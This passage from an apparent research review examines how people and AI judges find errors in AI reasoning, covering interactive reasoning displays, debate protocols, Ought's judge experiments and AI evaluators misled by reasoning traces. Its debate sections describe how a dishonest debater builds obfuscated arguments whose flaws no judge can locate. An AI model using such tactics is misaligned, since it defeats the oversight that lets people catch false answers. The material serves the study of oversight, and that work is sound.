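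The graph's lead would disappear if its readers accepted correct solutions about 15 percentage points less often. The experiment collected only about 30 judgements of correct solutions per display, so it could easily have missed a gap of that size. For example, if 27 of 30 people accepted the correct solution, the true rate could be from about 74% to 97%.

The paper also contains reporting errors. It prints the same test statistic, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to give the same value, so at least two are probably copying mistakes. The value for time looks especially doubtful, because the average times differ by at most 7 seconds and have standard deviations of about 40. One follow-up test has a U value of 300.8, which is impossible because U counts pairs of people, with ties counting as half. The percentages may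 still be correct, but someone would need to rerun the tests on the original data to be sure.

The displays did not differ significantly on any single type of error. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that interactive displays help with errors in general, not just particular kinds. But each display had only about 31 judgements per error type. If the graph improved accuracy by 12 points on one type, a comparison with prose would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a graph helps people notice a missing step, such as the one that would add the 14 adults in the bus problem.

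### Which feature made the difference?

Plain prose lacked the summary, the coloured variables and the second panel, so the gain could have come from any of these or from the combination. The experiment didn't add one feature at a time to the same prose, which could have separated their effects.

Showing one step at a time was probably not essential, because readers of the pseudocode display, which lacked this feature, did about as well as readers of stepped text. Colour alone is also an unlikely explanation, because colouring the facts in an answer made people accept more wrong answers in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. The summary and the second panel seem more plausible, because they let readers compare each step with the original numbers without scrolling. This is a guess, though, and colour may work differently alongside a summary.

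Participants' opinions don't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues asked people who used interactive displays to rate each feature. For the graph, 85% of ratings were neutral or positive for the second panel, the summary and the colours, and 97% were for showing one step at a time. People who like a display may rate all its features well, even those that don't help.

How the researchers produced the displays may also have affected the results. A language model generated them from solutions in which a tag marked the wrong step. The tag kept the error in the same place in every display, but the model could have made that step slightly more noticeable in some of them.

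### Why do two experiments point in different directions?

Zhou and colleagues found that structured displays beat prose, while Lim and colleagues concluded that prose beat more structured formats. The two experiments differ in so many ways that both results could be right.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The same solution redrawn in each display | A new solution written for each format |
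| What the structured versions add | Summary, colours, second panel, buttons | Plans, subquestions or templates, as text |
| What each person saw | One display, with ten different problems | Six versions of the same problem |
| Share of solutions with errors | 90% | About half for prose and subquestions |
| Types of injected error | Nine | Two |
| Faulty solutions in the pool | 450 | 42, six of them in prose |
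| Right step named in prose | 66.1% | 87.5% |

The main difference is what "structure" means. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and gave readers tools for checking it. The structured formats in Lim and colleagues' experiment gave people more or different text to check, without those tools. It is quite possible that a summary and a second panel help people find errors while a plan written out before the solution gets in the way.

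The baselines also left different amounts of room for improvement. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, readers of prose detected more than nine in ten errors, perhaps because they could compare several versions of the same problem. No format could have done much better. The prose errors also came from only six solutions, so a few obvious ones could have made prose look better than it is.

The share of wrong solutions also affects how much a display changes accuracy. If a display makes people reject 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong solutions, accuracy rises by 8 points when 90% of solutions are wrong, but doesn't change when half are. Lim and colleagues also reported false alarms separately, so the extra suspicion would appear in their results as more false alarms.

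Neither experiment put subquestions in an interactive view. To find out whether such a view helps people find errors in a subquestion tree, researchers would need to show the same subquestions with and without the view's added features, and include many more correct solutions.

### Editing the reasoning and catching its errors

Some interactive systems let people change the reasoning as well as read it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a system that turns a model's prose chain of thought into an editable tree. A second model divides the text into topics and subtopics, which appear one branch at a time. Users can edit, delete or add to any part of the tree. Where the reasoning depends on something about the user, such as their budget, Hippo pauses and prompts them for that information. It then gives the edited reasoning back to the original model, which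 writes a new answer from it.

Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an editable block of text for another. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money but refuse help. Participants then rated both systems from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
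| I was aware of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I was cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Every participant answered Hippo's questions and added or regenerated something, but they rarely edited the tree while it was growing unless Hippo prompted them to. One said the reasoning made a lot of sense, so there was no need to change it. With the block of text, only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. Another participant knew the text was editable but said, "I don't know where to start."

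According to the paper, Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous reasoning, but the study did not measure how many errors people caught. This would have been difficult because the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. For the same reason, the ratings can't show whether people's extra confidence was justified. Seven participants said they became more cautious about the final answer after working with the tree, and seven said they became less cautious. One of those who became less cautious explained that they trusted the answer to reflect their feedback.

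Steering a model can correct an error, but somebody has to notice the error first. Suppose a model uses a tree to work out the price of buses for 140 pupils. A user who sees that the adults are missing can add them, and the model will probably change its answer from £630 to £840. A user who doesn't notice might add that the school prefers to travel early, and the new answer would reflect that preference but still give the wrong price. Users can also introduce mistakes, and Pang and colleagues warn that biased feedback could lead to a harmful answer that the user trusts more.

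Hippo also highlights the parts of the tree that are similar in meaning to each sentence of the answer. A highlighted part may not have produced the sentence, so checking it and finding nothing wrong shows only that the two texts agree.

*Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) takes a similar approach to decisions based on long reports. Its system divides the reasoning into parts such as goals, assumptions, options and consequences, and lets the user correct each part before it writes the next. It also searches the report for passages that support or contradict each claim. If it finds contradicting evidence or too little support, it switches the claim off, and later steps ignore that claim unless the user switches it back on.

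The paper illustrates this with an imaginary student who is using a 290-page report on the future of jobs to choose a career. The system switches off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. The student opens the chart, decides that his own situation is different, and switches the assumption back on. The user can thus compare a specific claim with a specific piece of evidence. But if the system misreads a passage and switches off a true claim, and the user trusts the default setting, the rest of the reasoning will omit that claim.

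Thirteen people made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, a commercial reasoning model. They used Criticality's controls to correct the reasoning as it developed, and often preferred Criticality to ChatGPT. Raters who didn't know which system a person had used gave higher marks to the justifications people wrote with Criticality. Their marks are better evidence than users' own ratings, but a good justification doesn't show that its writer caught any mistakes. Criticality also writes a summary of the decision and its evidence, which alone could have improved the justifications.

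Another experiment measured something closer to error detection. KAIST's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) describes an AI search interface that prompts readers to check each sentence of an answer, without telling them whether the sentence is true. In a test with 16 people, the prompts made them significantly better at filtering out distorted claims, but took more time and effort than an interface in which a model judged the claims for them. Prompts like these may also increase false alarms, since people in the experiment by He and colleagues rejected more correct verdicts when they had to judge each fact first.

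### Do people open folded reasoning?

Reasoning models can write thousands of words about a simple problem, so many interactive views show a short overview and let the reader open the details. Designers call this progressive disclosure. In a folded tree, the reader might first see only "Work out the number of buses: 4", then click to see the division and the rounding.

Showing a solution one step at a time hides less than folding a tree does. A reader who presses "next" until the end has seen every step, but a reader of a folded tree can reach the answer without seeing most of the reasoning. The results for stepped text therefore don't show that folding is safe.

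In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested folding directly with 18 people. A model divided DeepSeek R1's reasoning into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and summarized each one. Clicking on a phase showed its smaller parts, and clicking again showed the original text. One display arranged the phases as a timeline and another as large blocks. Each person used both displays and the raw text, each with a different problem.

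| Display | Quality of people's summaries (median, 0 to 2) | Judged the answer correctly | Found where the model became confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 1.0 | 17 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Timeline | 1.5 | 16 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Blocks | 1.5 | 17 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The folded displays helped people describe the model's general approach, and people found them easier to use. They did not help people judge the answer, but the problems were so easy that there was almost no room for improvement. The last column is more relevant to localization, because people had to find a particular point in the reasoning. They did slightly better with the blocks and slightly worse with the timeline than with the raw text, but with 18 people these differences could be chance. The displays did not save significant time either, perhaps because clicking took up the time saved on reading.

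Summaries can also discourage people from looking further. In one example from the paper, R1 works out that a girl needs another $5 to buy a wallet, then checks its answer in several ways. In the summary of these checks, the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". The answer is right, but if R1 had repeated the same mistake in every check, a similar summary would have reassured readers when they most needed to look at the details.

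Direct evidence on how often people open folded reasoning is hard to find. Zhou and colleagues recorded every click on their interactive displays but did not publish the counts, so we can't tell how often people went back to an earlier step. Felder and colleagues interviewed four experts about early designs, and all four started with the summaries and looked at details selectively. One said that after reading the summaries, "I would just not click the other small boxes."

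Hippo showed the whole tree at first and let people collapse branches. None of the 16 participants collapsed any while the tree was growing, and three did afterwards. Some said they wanted to see all the reasoning as it appeared. This suggests people may read much more when the details are already open, although study participants who have just learned about a new tool are probably more attentive than ordinary users.

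By their own estimates, however, two of the 16 participants never read a model's reasoning before the study, and nine read it for only one to three answers in every ten. These estimates cover any reasoning a model displays, not particular branches of a tree. Records of how people use cited links also suggest that most people don't open optional details, but following a link leads to another website and takes more effort than unfolding a line of text.

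A simple calculation shows how much opening rates matter. If an error is visible only after the reader opens the right branch, then

P(right step named) = P(branch opened) × P(right step named once it is open)

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people correctly named the step containing the error 85.2% of the time with a fully visible graph and 66.1% of the time with prose. If a folded version of the graph worked equally well, but only when readers opened the right branch, they would have to open that branch about 78% of the time to match prose. If they opened it 20% of the time, they would name the right step in only 17% of faulty solutions.

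A system could try to raise that rate by marking the branches that seem to contain errors. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) combine a folded view with an automatic error finder in *ReasoningLens*, but they tested only how well models organised the reasoning and found its flaws, not whether the display helped people. The best model found about 80% of the injected flaws, which included needless repetition and unsafe content as well as mistakes, but only 48% of the logical errors. A reader who opened only the marked branches would therefore miss about half of the logical errors.

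## How should an evaluator with little time move through a reasoning tree?

If an evaluator can't open every branch of a reasoning tree but something shows which branch is at fault, they are far more likely to find a single error by following that branch down than by checking parts at random. But a long argument can be wrong without anyone knowing which branch to follow. A few checks will then find the error only by luck, unless it takes many errors to make the conclusion wrong.

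### Random checks or a single path?

Suppose a tree splits every question in two, six levels deep. It has 2⁶ = 64 subquestions at the bottom level, and the answer to one of them is wrong. The evaluator has time to check seven steps.

If they check seven end points at random, they find the error with probability 7/64, or about 11%. They could instead start at the top, decide which of the two branches contains the error, and repeat until they reach an end point. This takes six choices and one final check. If each choice is right with probability p, then

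P(error found) = p⁶

This is 0.53 if each choice is right 90% of the time and 0.26 if each is right 80% of the time. The table gives the same comparison for smaller and larger trees, with one more random check than there are levels.

| Levels | End points | Random checks | Path, choices 90% right | Path, choices 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| 6 | 64 | 11% | 53% | 26% |
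| 10 | 1,024 | 1% | 35% | 11% |

In the tree with 64 end points, an evaluator has to choose the right branch about 69% of the time for following a path to find the error more often than random checks would in the same time. If comparing two branches takes twice as long as checking one end point, the same time allows 13 random checks, and the required accuracy rises to about 77%. An evaluator who chooses branches by tossing a coin finds the error on average once in 64 attempts, which is worse than random checking because they reach only one end point in the time it takes to check several at random.

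The calculation assumes that a wrong answer at the bottom makes the answers above it wrong too, and that the evaluator can tell from those answers which branch contains the error. In the bus problem, the total price of £630 depends on the number of buses and the price of each. An evaluator who doubts that 3 buses can hold 154 people knows which branch to open. If both branches look equally plausible, the evaluator can't tell from the wrong total which one to open.

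It also assumes the error is at an end point. The tree has 63 places where two subanswers combine, and checking only the end points doesn't test them. An evaluator following a path passes six of these places, so they might notice a missing subquestion.

### What could point to the right branch?

Evaluators can use their own knowledge to decide which branch to follow. They may not be able to solve the whole problem, but they can estimate some intermediate answers, and even a poor estimate is often enough to choose between two branches. This works less well on unfamiliar topics, where people most need help.

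The AI system could also state how confident it is in each subanswer, but this helps only if the system is less confident where it is wrong. If the less confident branch is the faulty one 70% of the time, an evaluator who follows it at each split reaches the error in about 12% of trees, barely more than with random checks. A missing subquestion, like the one in Xu and colleagues' questions about deception, has no confidence score.

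A third possible signal is an objection to a branch from a second AI system. This signal doesn't depend on the first system to report uncertainty, and the second system can object to the list of subquestions as well as to the answers. Developers could test any of these signals by planting errors in trees and counting how often the signal leads evaluators to them, although natural errors may be harder to trace.

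### Debate as a path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two competing AI systems should choose the path. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

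In one example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems are asked where someone should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first argues that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Neither lists all the other considerations, such as beaches and weather. A system that drops its argument and suggests Hawaii instead has conceded. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on a huge tree of possible games, but one game between strong players is evidence about which move was better.

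Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how following one path can expose a false answer. In a small version, suppose a system says there are 19 primes from 0 to 63, when there are 18, because it has counted 51. It must then say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to 19. Its opponent picks the half with the wrong figure, and the two repeat this with that half until one number is left.

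| Range in dispute | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 63 | 19 | 18 |
| 32 to 63 | 8 | 7 |
| 48 to 63 | 4 | 3 |
| 48 to 55 | 2 | 1 |
| 48 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

In the earlier tree with 64 end points, the opponent makes all six choices correctly because it can count the primes itself. The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 51 is 3 × 17.

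Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, debate can in principle settle a very large class of problems with a judge who does only a modest amount of work. They also tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a small classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only six pixels of each image and recognised the digit 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% when two competing systems chose the pixels. Because the judge was a program, the result doesn't show how well people would judge an argument in words.

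### Judges who could read 650 characters

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments that tested a similar idea on people. A judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, so they never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong one. Neither could invent quotations or lie about where they appeared.

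The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' two answers and could ask further questions under the same rules. The first judge therefore relied on subanswers that other judges had chosen. If every judge used all six questions, a tree with three levels below the first judge would need 259 judges.

Ought had not shown that this method worked reliably, and gave no accuracy figures. Participants did not develop the good general strategies for choosing questions that Ought had hoped for. The malicious expert sometimes won because somebody misread a question or a passage. One tree was still unfinished after more than two months, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments for its 42 subquestions.

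Ought handled the growing trees with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agreed to explore only one path and each accepted the other's answers in the rest of the tree. This makes the work manageable, but it relies on the honest expert to choose a path that exposes the lie.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, these experiments deliberately made the honest expert's task hard by giving malicious experts extra advantages, to imitate very powerful opponents. Rohin Shah, who wrote the newsletter, found the work too exploratory to support big conclusions. Ought later tested simpler trees in its film-review experiment and ended this line of experiments in late 2019.

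### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The main objection to debate is that the second system may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports debates with human debaters and judges, mostly about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano improved the rules several times. For instance, a dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but together suggested something false, so they added a question to each round about which answer the claims supported as a whole. An honest debater could pursue that question, which gives debate a way to reach a missing subquestion.

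They could not fix a problem they call obfuscated arguments. A simplified example uses RSA-2048, the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and splits the claim into two parts, that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one part is false but can't say which, because that requires information about the factors that nobody can work out in a reasonable time. Splitting the range again leads to the same problem.

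Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, but they found that debaters could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. To build one, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest person would say, and it should support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many such steps, the debater may have collected enough unnoticed false claims to defend a false answer easily.

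At the early branch points of the resulting trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, so an evaluator would choose correctly about half the time. At that rate, following one path through a tree with 64 end points finds the flaw once in 64 attempts.

A judge can't reject every argument like this, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano give partial trees for honest arguments that already had 20 to 30 parts, with much of the tree unexplored. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often need to be at least 99% confident about an end point, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable. Even if each of 64 independent subanswers had a 99% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 53% of the time.

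The evidence consists of worked examples from a small group of trained participants, so it doesn't show how often AI systems would produce such arguments. It does show that skilled people could produce them about ordinary physics without relying on cryptography.

### When a few random checks are enough

Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can still trust an argument if random checks would expose its flaws. Random checks can do this if the argument is small, or if it would take many flaws to make its conclusion wrong. The price of the buses doesn't meet the second condition, because one rounding mistake changes it. A claim that most studies support a drug may meet it, because the claim can still be true if a few of the studies are bad.

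Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, develop a method for arguments that can survive some errors. Suppose a conclusion stays the same whenever no more than a share ε of the end points are wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, more than that share must be wrong, so n independent random checks miss every error with probability of at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 10%, 29 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error, whether the tree has a thousand end points or a million. But if only one of 64 end points is wrong, it takes 61 checks to have the same chance of finding it.

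In a test of the full method, a program verified computations that used up to about 67 million answers from an image classifier, which stood in for human judgement. The program looked up only about 76 of those answers. The method also checks how the answers combine, which requires the reasoning to be a precise computation. A tree in ordinary language isn't one, so someone would still have to check how its answers combine.

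The program also resets the AI system to an earlier saved state before asking about another part, so the system can't adjust each answer to fit the previous questions. An evaluator who asks a chatbot for one step after another in the same conversation doesn't have this protection.

### Winning without finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds to the objection by giving the second system an easier job. The first system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the second, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, predicts whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. At the bottom of the tree, a human judges one small claim. The prover earns points for correct predictions and for giving an answer that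 the estimator's initial probability supports.

Suppose neither system knows which of the 64 end points is wrong. The estimator can give each half of the tree a 50% chance of containing the error, each quarter a 25% chance, and so on down to 1/64 for each end point. Whatever path the prover chooses will probably end at a sound subanswer, which the estimator gave a 63/64 chance of being right. That estimate is nearly correct, so the prover gains little from hiding the flaw.

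An honest prover can win if two assumptions hold. It must be able to answer every subclaim in its own tree correctly, and the tree must be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then at every split

P(combined answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable tree. In the paper's example, two thirds of studies say that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. Here ρ is 4.

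The tree with one fatal flaw is not stable. If both halves must be right, doubts about them can add up, so ρ is 2 at every split. According to the paper, the number of debates needed to produce a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. For six levels, that is 2⁶ = 64, no better than checking all 64 end points. A tree that splits each claim into ten subclaims over three levels has 1,000 end points, and if its ρ is 4, the same rule gives only 64 debates. However, the paper's bound on the estimator's computing grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims per split, a factor of about a billion when q is 10.

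The estimator can beat even unstable false arguments, so the method errs towards rejection. It may reject a correct argument that depends on every detail, such as a long proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that systems could write mathematical claims in a form a computer can check, and keep this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions during training, not the verdict on any one question. It might help developers train a more honest system, but an evaluator with one tree can't use it to choose which branch to open. The work is purely theoretical so far, and a July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly.

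### Saving experts' time

When there are many AI solutions and few experts, the experts also need to decide which solutions to read. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built an AI filter for mathematical solutions, designed to reject as many wrong ones as possible while rejecting at most 5% of the right ones.

The filter splits a solution into two parts and each part into two again. A model looks for errors in the whole solution and in every part, always with the full text available. It flags many possible errors, some of them mistakenly. A validator then judges separately whether each one is real and serious enough to make the solution wrong. It repeats this 16 times, and the filter rejects the solution if the validator judges any one error serious in enough of those rounds.

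The table shows the share of wrong solutions rejected under the 5% limit. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the researchers chose because it was relatively weak.

| Problems | 16 votes on the whole solution | Suspected errors judged separately | Same, with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad level) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
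| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Suppose 5 of every 100 solutions are right. Without a filter, experts would read 20 solutions for each right one. At the rates for the university competition, filtering by votes on whole solutions would reduce that to about 13, and filtering by separate judgments of suspected errors would reduce it to about 7.

Most of the benefit came from the first two levels of splitting. The same model was also much better at assessing a specified error than a whole solution. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 on research-level errors and 0.68 on research-level solutions. This supports the idea that evaluators benefit from a signal that points to a particular place.

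Nie and colleagues set the rejection thresholds using correct solutions from the test itself, so the filter may do somewhat worse on new ones. They also counted solutions rather than the minutes experts spend on them. The filter failed to find or confirm the errors in the wrong solutions that pass it, so experts may get little guidance on the cases left for them.

Nie and colleagues used the filter with stronger models to review 11 mathematical preprints by OpenAI, and it found mistakes in all of them. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions remained valid after corrections.

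### A fair test with equal budgets

More checking isn't always better, because people make mistakes when they check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses an evaluator who accepts a claim only after it passes a series of checks. As in Ought's film-review experiment, each extra check makes a wrong claim less likely to pass, but also gives the evaluator another chance to reject a right claim by mistake.

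In one of their numerical examples, a properly performed check lets a wrong claim pass 20% of the time. The evaluator performs the first check properly with probability 98.5%, and this falls by 0.1 percentage points with each further check. The goal is to accept at most 10% of wrong claims and at least 80% of right ones. Any fixed number of checks from 2 to 11 guarantees this. With one check, too many wrong claims could pass, and with 12 or more, the evaluator could reject too many right ones.

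Weak checks can make the goal unreachable. Another example is a conference schedule that may break one of its 100 requirements. If the organiser picks requirements to check at random and does 90% of the checks properly, they need more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule at or below 5%, partly because random draws can repeat. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the broken requirement about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Random sampling saves effort only when the evaluator can accept a lower chance of finding the error, or when there are many errors to find.

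Zhang and colleagues tested related dialogues only between AI models, and write that it is still unknown whether people can perform such checks reliably. They propose a human study with three conditions:

- People review the whole claim in one go.
- People check separate parts, using a fixed and indexed set of evidence.
- People check separate parts, but receive the evidence when they ask for it.

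Everyone would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions and looking for evidence. They would also have the same claims, source records and tools, and researchers would randomly assign people to conditions within groups of similar expertise. Comparing the first two conditions would show whether splitting helps. Because the last two conditions would use the same evidence and checks, comparing them would show whether requesting evidence helps.

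The researchers would mainly measure how the rates of accepting wrong claims and rejecting right ones change as people get more rounds within the same budget. They would also record which parts people chose, what evidence they saw and why they stopped. If people rejected a right claim, these records could show whether the evidence was missing or misread.

Earlier experiments with people cover only parts of this question. Neither Ought's reading-limit experiments nor Felder and colleagues' test of folded reasoning measured how well one person with a fixed budget finds a hidden flaw in an expandable tree. It isn't clear that anyone has measured this.

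The proposed study could answer that question if one condition used an expandable tree with an error at a known place. Researchers could count how often people choose the faulty branch at each level and compare their success rate at finding the error with that of random checks. In a tree with 64 end points, about 20 attempts per method would usually be enough to detect the difference between success rates of 53% and 11%. If people chose the right branch only 80% of the time, each method would need about 100 attempts.

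## Does the format matter to AI evaluators too?

Format can affect AI evaluators even more than it affects people. In one study, models that could reject most wrong answers accepted most of them after reading another model's reasoning. Splitting a solution or question into small checks usually helps models find errors, but often makes them reject more right answers too.

The format's effect on AI evaluators matters because AI models now do much of the checking, such as scoring solutions and choosing between candidate answers. Researchers can also test models on far more items than they can test people on. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers to 4,444 problems, producing about eight million verdicts. By contrast, Lim and colleagues' comparison of six formats had 50 participants.

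### Does reading the reasoning help a model judge an answer?

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers with and without the reasoning behind them. A judge replied "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not, and could not reason in writing first. The table shows results for 500 factual questions answered by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that got 23% of them right. The paper reports mistakes as shares of all answers, so the rates here are recalculated separately for right and wrong answers.

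| Judge | Right answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Discrimination, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84%, 96% | 50%, 86% | 0.35, 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94%, 94% | 58%, 74% | 0.36, 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 89%, 83% | 30%, 29% | 0.58, 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91%, 75% | 45%, 23% | 0.46, 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91%, 56% | 29%, 8% | 0.62, 0.48 |

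The two weaker judges, at the top of the table, accepted many more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence, but only one of the three strong judges, DeepSeek, got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude got worse at this, even though its accuracy rose from 76% to 84%. Most of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more answers, and Claude also rejected many more right ones.

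Reasoning written by a stronger model misled every judge that Tu and colleagues tested on it. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the factual questions, GPT-4o accepted 17% of its wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. Claude's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 12% to 63%. Their discrimination between right and wrong answers fell from about 0.8 to 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude.

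The people in Palod and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, did not accept more wrong answers when they saw DeepSeek R1's full trace. But they could barely judge the exam answers without help, so their judgement had little room to get worse. The models could already judge most of the factual answers, and the reasoning seems to have led them to abandon correct judgements. Arguments similarly weakened people's judgement on the common-sense questions.

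On 70 right and 70 wrong answers to mathematics competition problems, five of six judges were worse at telling right from wrong when they saw the reasoning, although mathematical working ought to be more useful to a judge because each step can be checked. GPT-4o's discrimination score fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.36 to 0.16. Only the small Llama 3.1 8B improved, from 0.06 to 0.27.

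Reasoning before the verdict might help AI judges, but the models in the study by Zhou and colleagues did this and still missed many errors by strong models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to carry an early mistake consistently through the rest of the solution, while weak ones often contradict themselves. People also find a wrong explanation easier to reject when it contradicts itself.

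Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which caused a different kind of mistake. On hard problems, when a judge rejected a right answer, its own solution contained an error 39% of the time.

Small changes to the text can also sway a model. Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate, for right and wrong answers together, fell from 49% to 18%, but only to 39% when the same sentences came at the end. A person would probably find the sentences odd and skip them, although the study didn't test this.

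### Linking each step to the steps it needs

A model checking one step of a long solution may be distracted by irrelevant earlier steps. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by having a model list each step's premises, which are the earlier steps needed to verify it. The model then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only those premises. Finally, a program traces these premises and marks any otherwise sound step that depends on a faulty one.

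In the bus problem, the model should flag the step that rounds 3.2 buses down to 3. The multiplication 3 × £210 = £630 is correct, but the program would mark it too, because it uses the faulty number of buses.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B labeled a step correctly with all the earlier steps as context and with only the premises.

| Type of solution | School problems, all steps | School problems, premises | Competition problems, all steps | Competition problems, premises |
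|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural errors | 58% | 75% | 56% | 71% |
| Injected errors | 77% | 86% | 73% | 79% |
| No errors | 99% | 95% | 96% | 78% |

Across seven models and four sets of problems, average accuracy rose in 27 of 28 comparisons, by up to 17 points. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which got worse on competition problems. Most models also mislabelled more steps in correct solutions, sometimes many more, as the last row shows.

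Much of the improvement came from steps that inherit an earlier mistake. In faulty solutions to school problems, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on those steps rose from 12% to 58%, while its accuracy on new errors rose from 61% to 75%. For GPT-4o, accuracy on new errors rose only from 48% to 55%. Better labels on inherited errors don't help an evaluator who stops at the first error.

The experiment also doesn't show that the links caused the whole gain. The ordinary method had the model choose between four labels in one prompt, while the new one had it judge arithmetic and logic separately. Asking two simpler questions may have helped by itself.

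Links can also spread a checker's mistakes. In *When the Chain Breaks*, 44% of false alarms were on steps that depended on another step the checker had wrongly rejected. In one solution, the checker flagged 18 steps in a row because it had compared a single claim about sums of consecutive integers with a similar but different claim. The interactive view lets a person trace such a run back to the claim that started it, so the links may help people even when the checker is wrong.

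A method that uses less compute is to break the solution into small claims and have the model answer only whether each one is correct. *NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked the model about each claim three times, took the majority answer, and reported the first claim that failed. It used solutions that Zheng and colleagues had collected, in which experts had marked the first error. The table compares this method with eight votes on the whole solution, using Llama 3.3 70B.

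| Problems | First error located, whole solution | First error located, small claims | Correct solutions accepted, whole solution | Correct solutions accepted, small claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school | 73% | 57% | 97% | 92% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 28% | 42% | 91% | 65% |

On the olympiad problems, the paper's main score, F1, rose from 43.0 to 50.7 even though the model rejected far more correct solutions. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates, so it can rise when the rates move closer together even if their ordinary average falls. Here that average fell from 59% to 53%. Over all four sets of problems, this model's mean F1 was 58.0 with either method.

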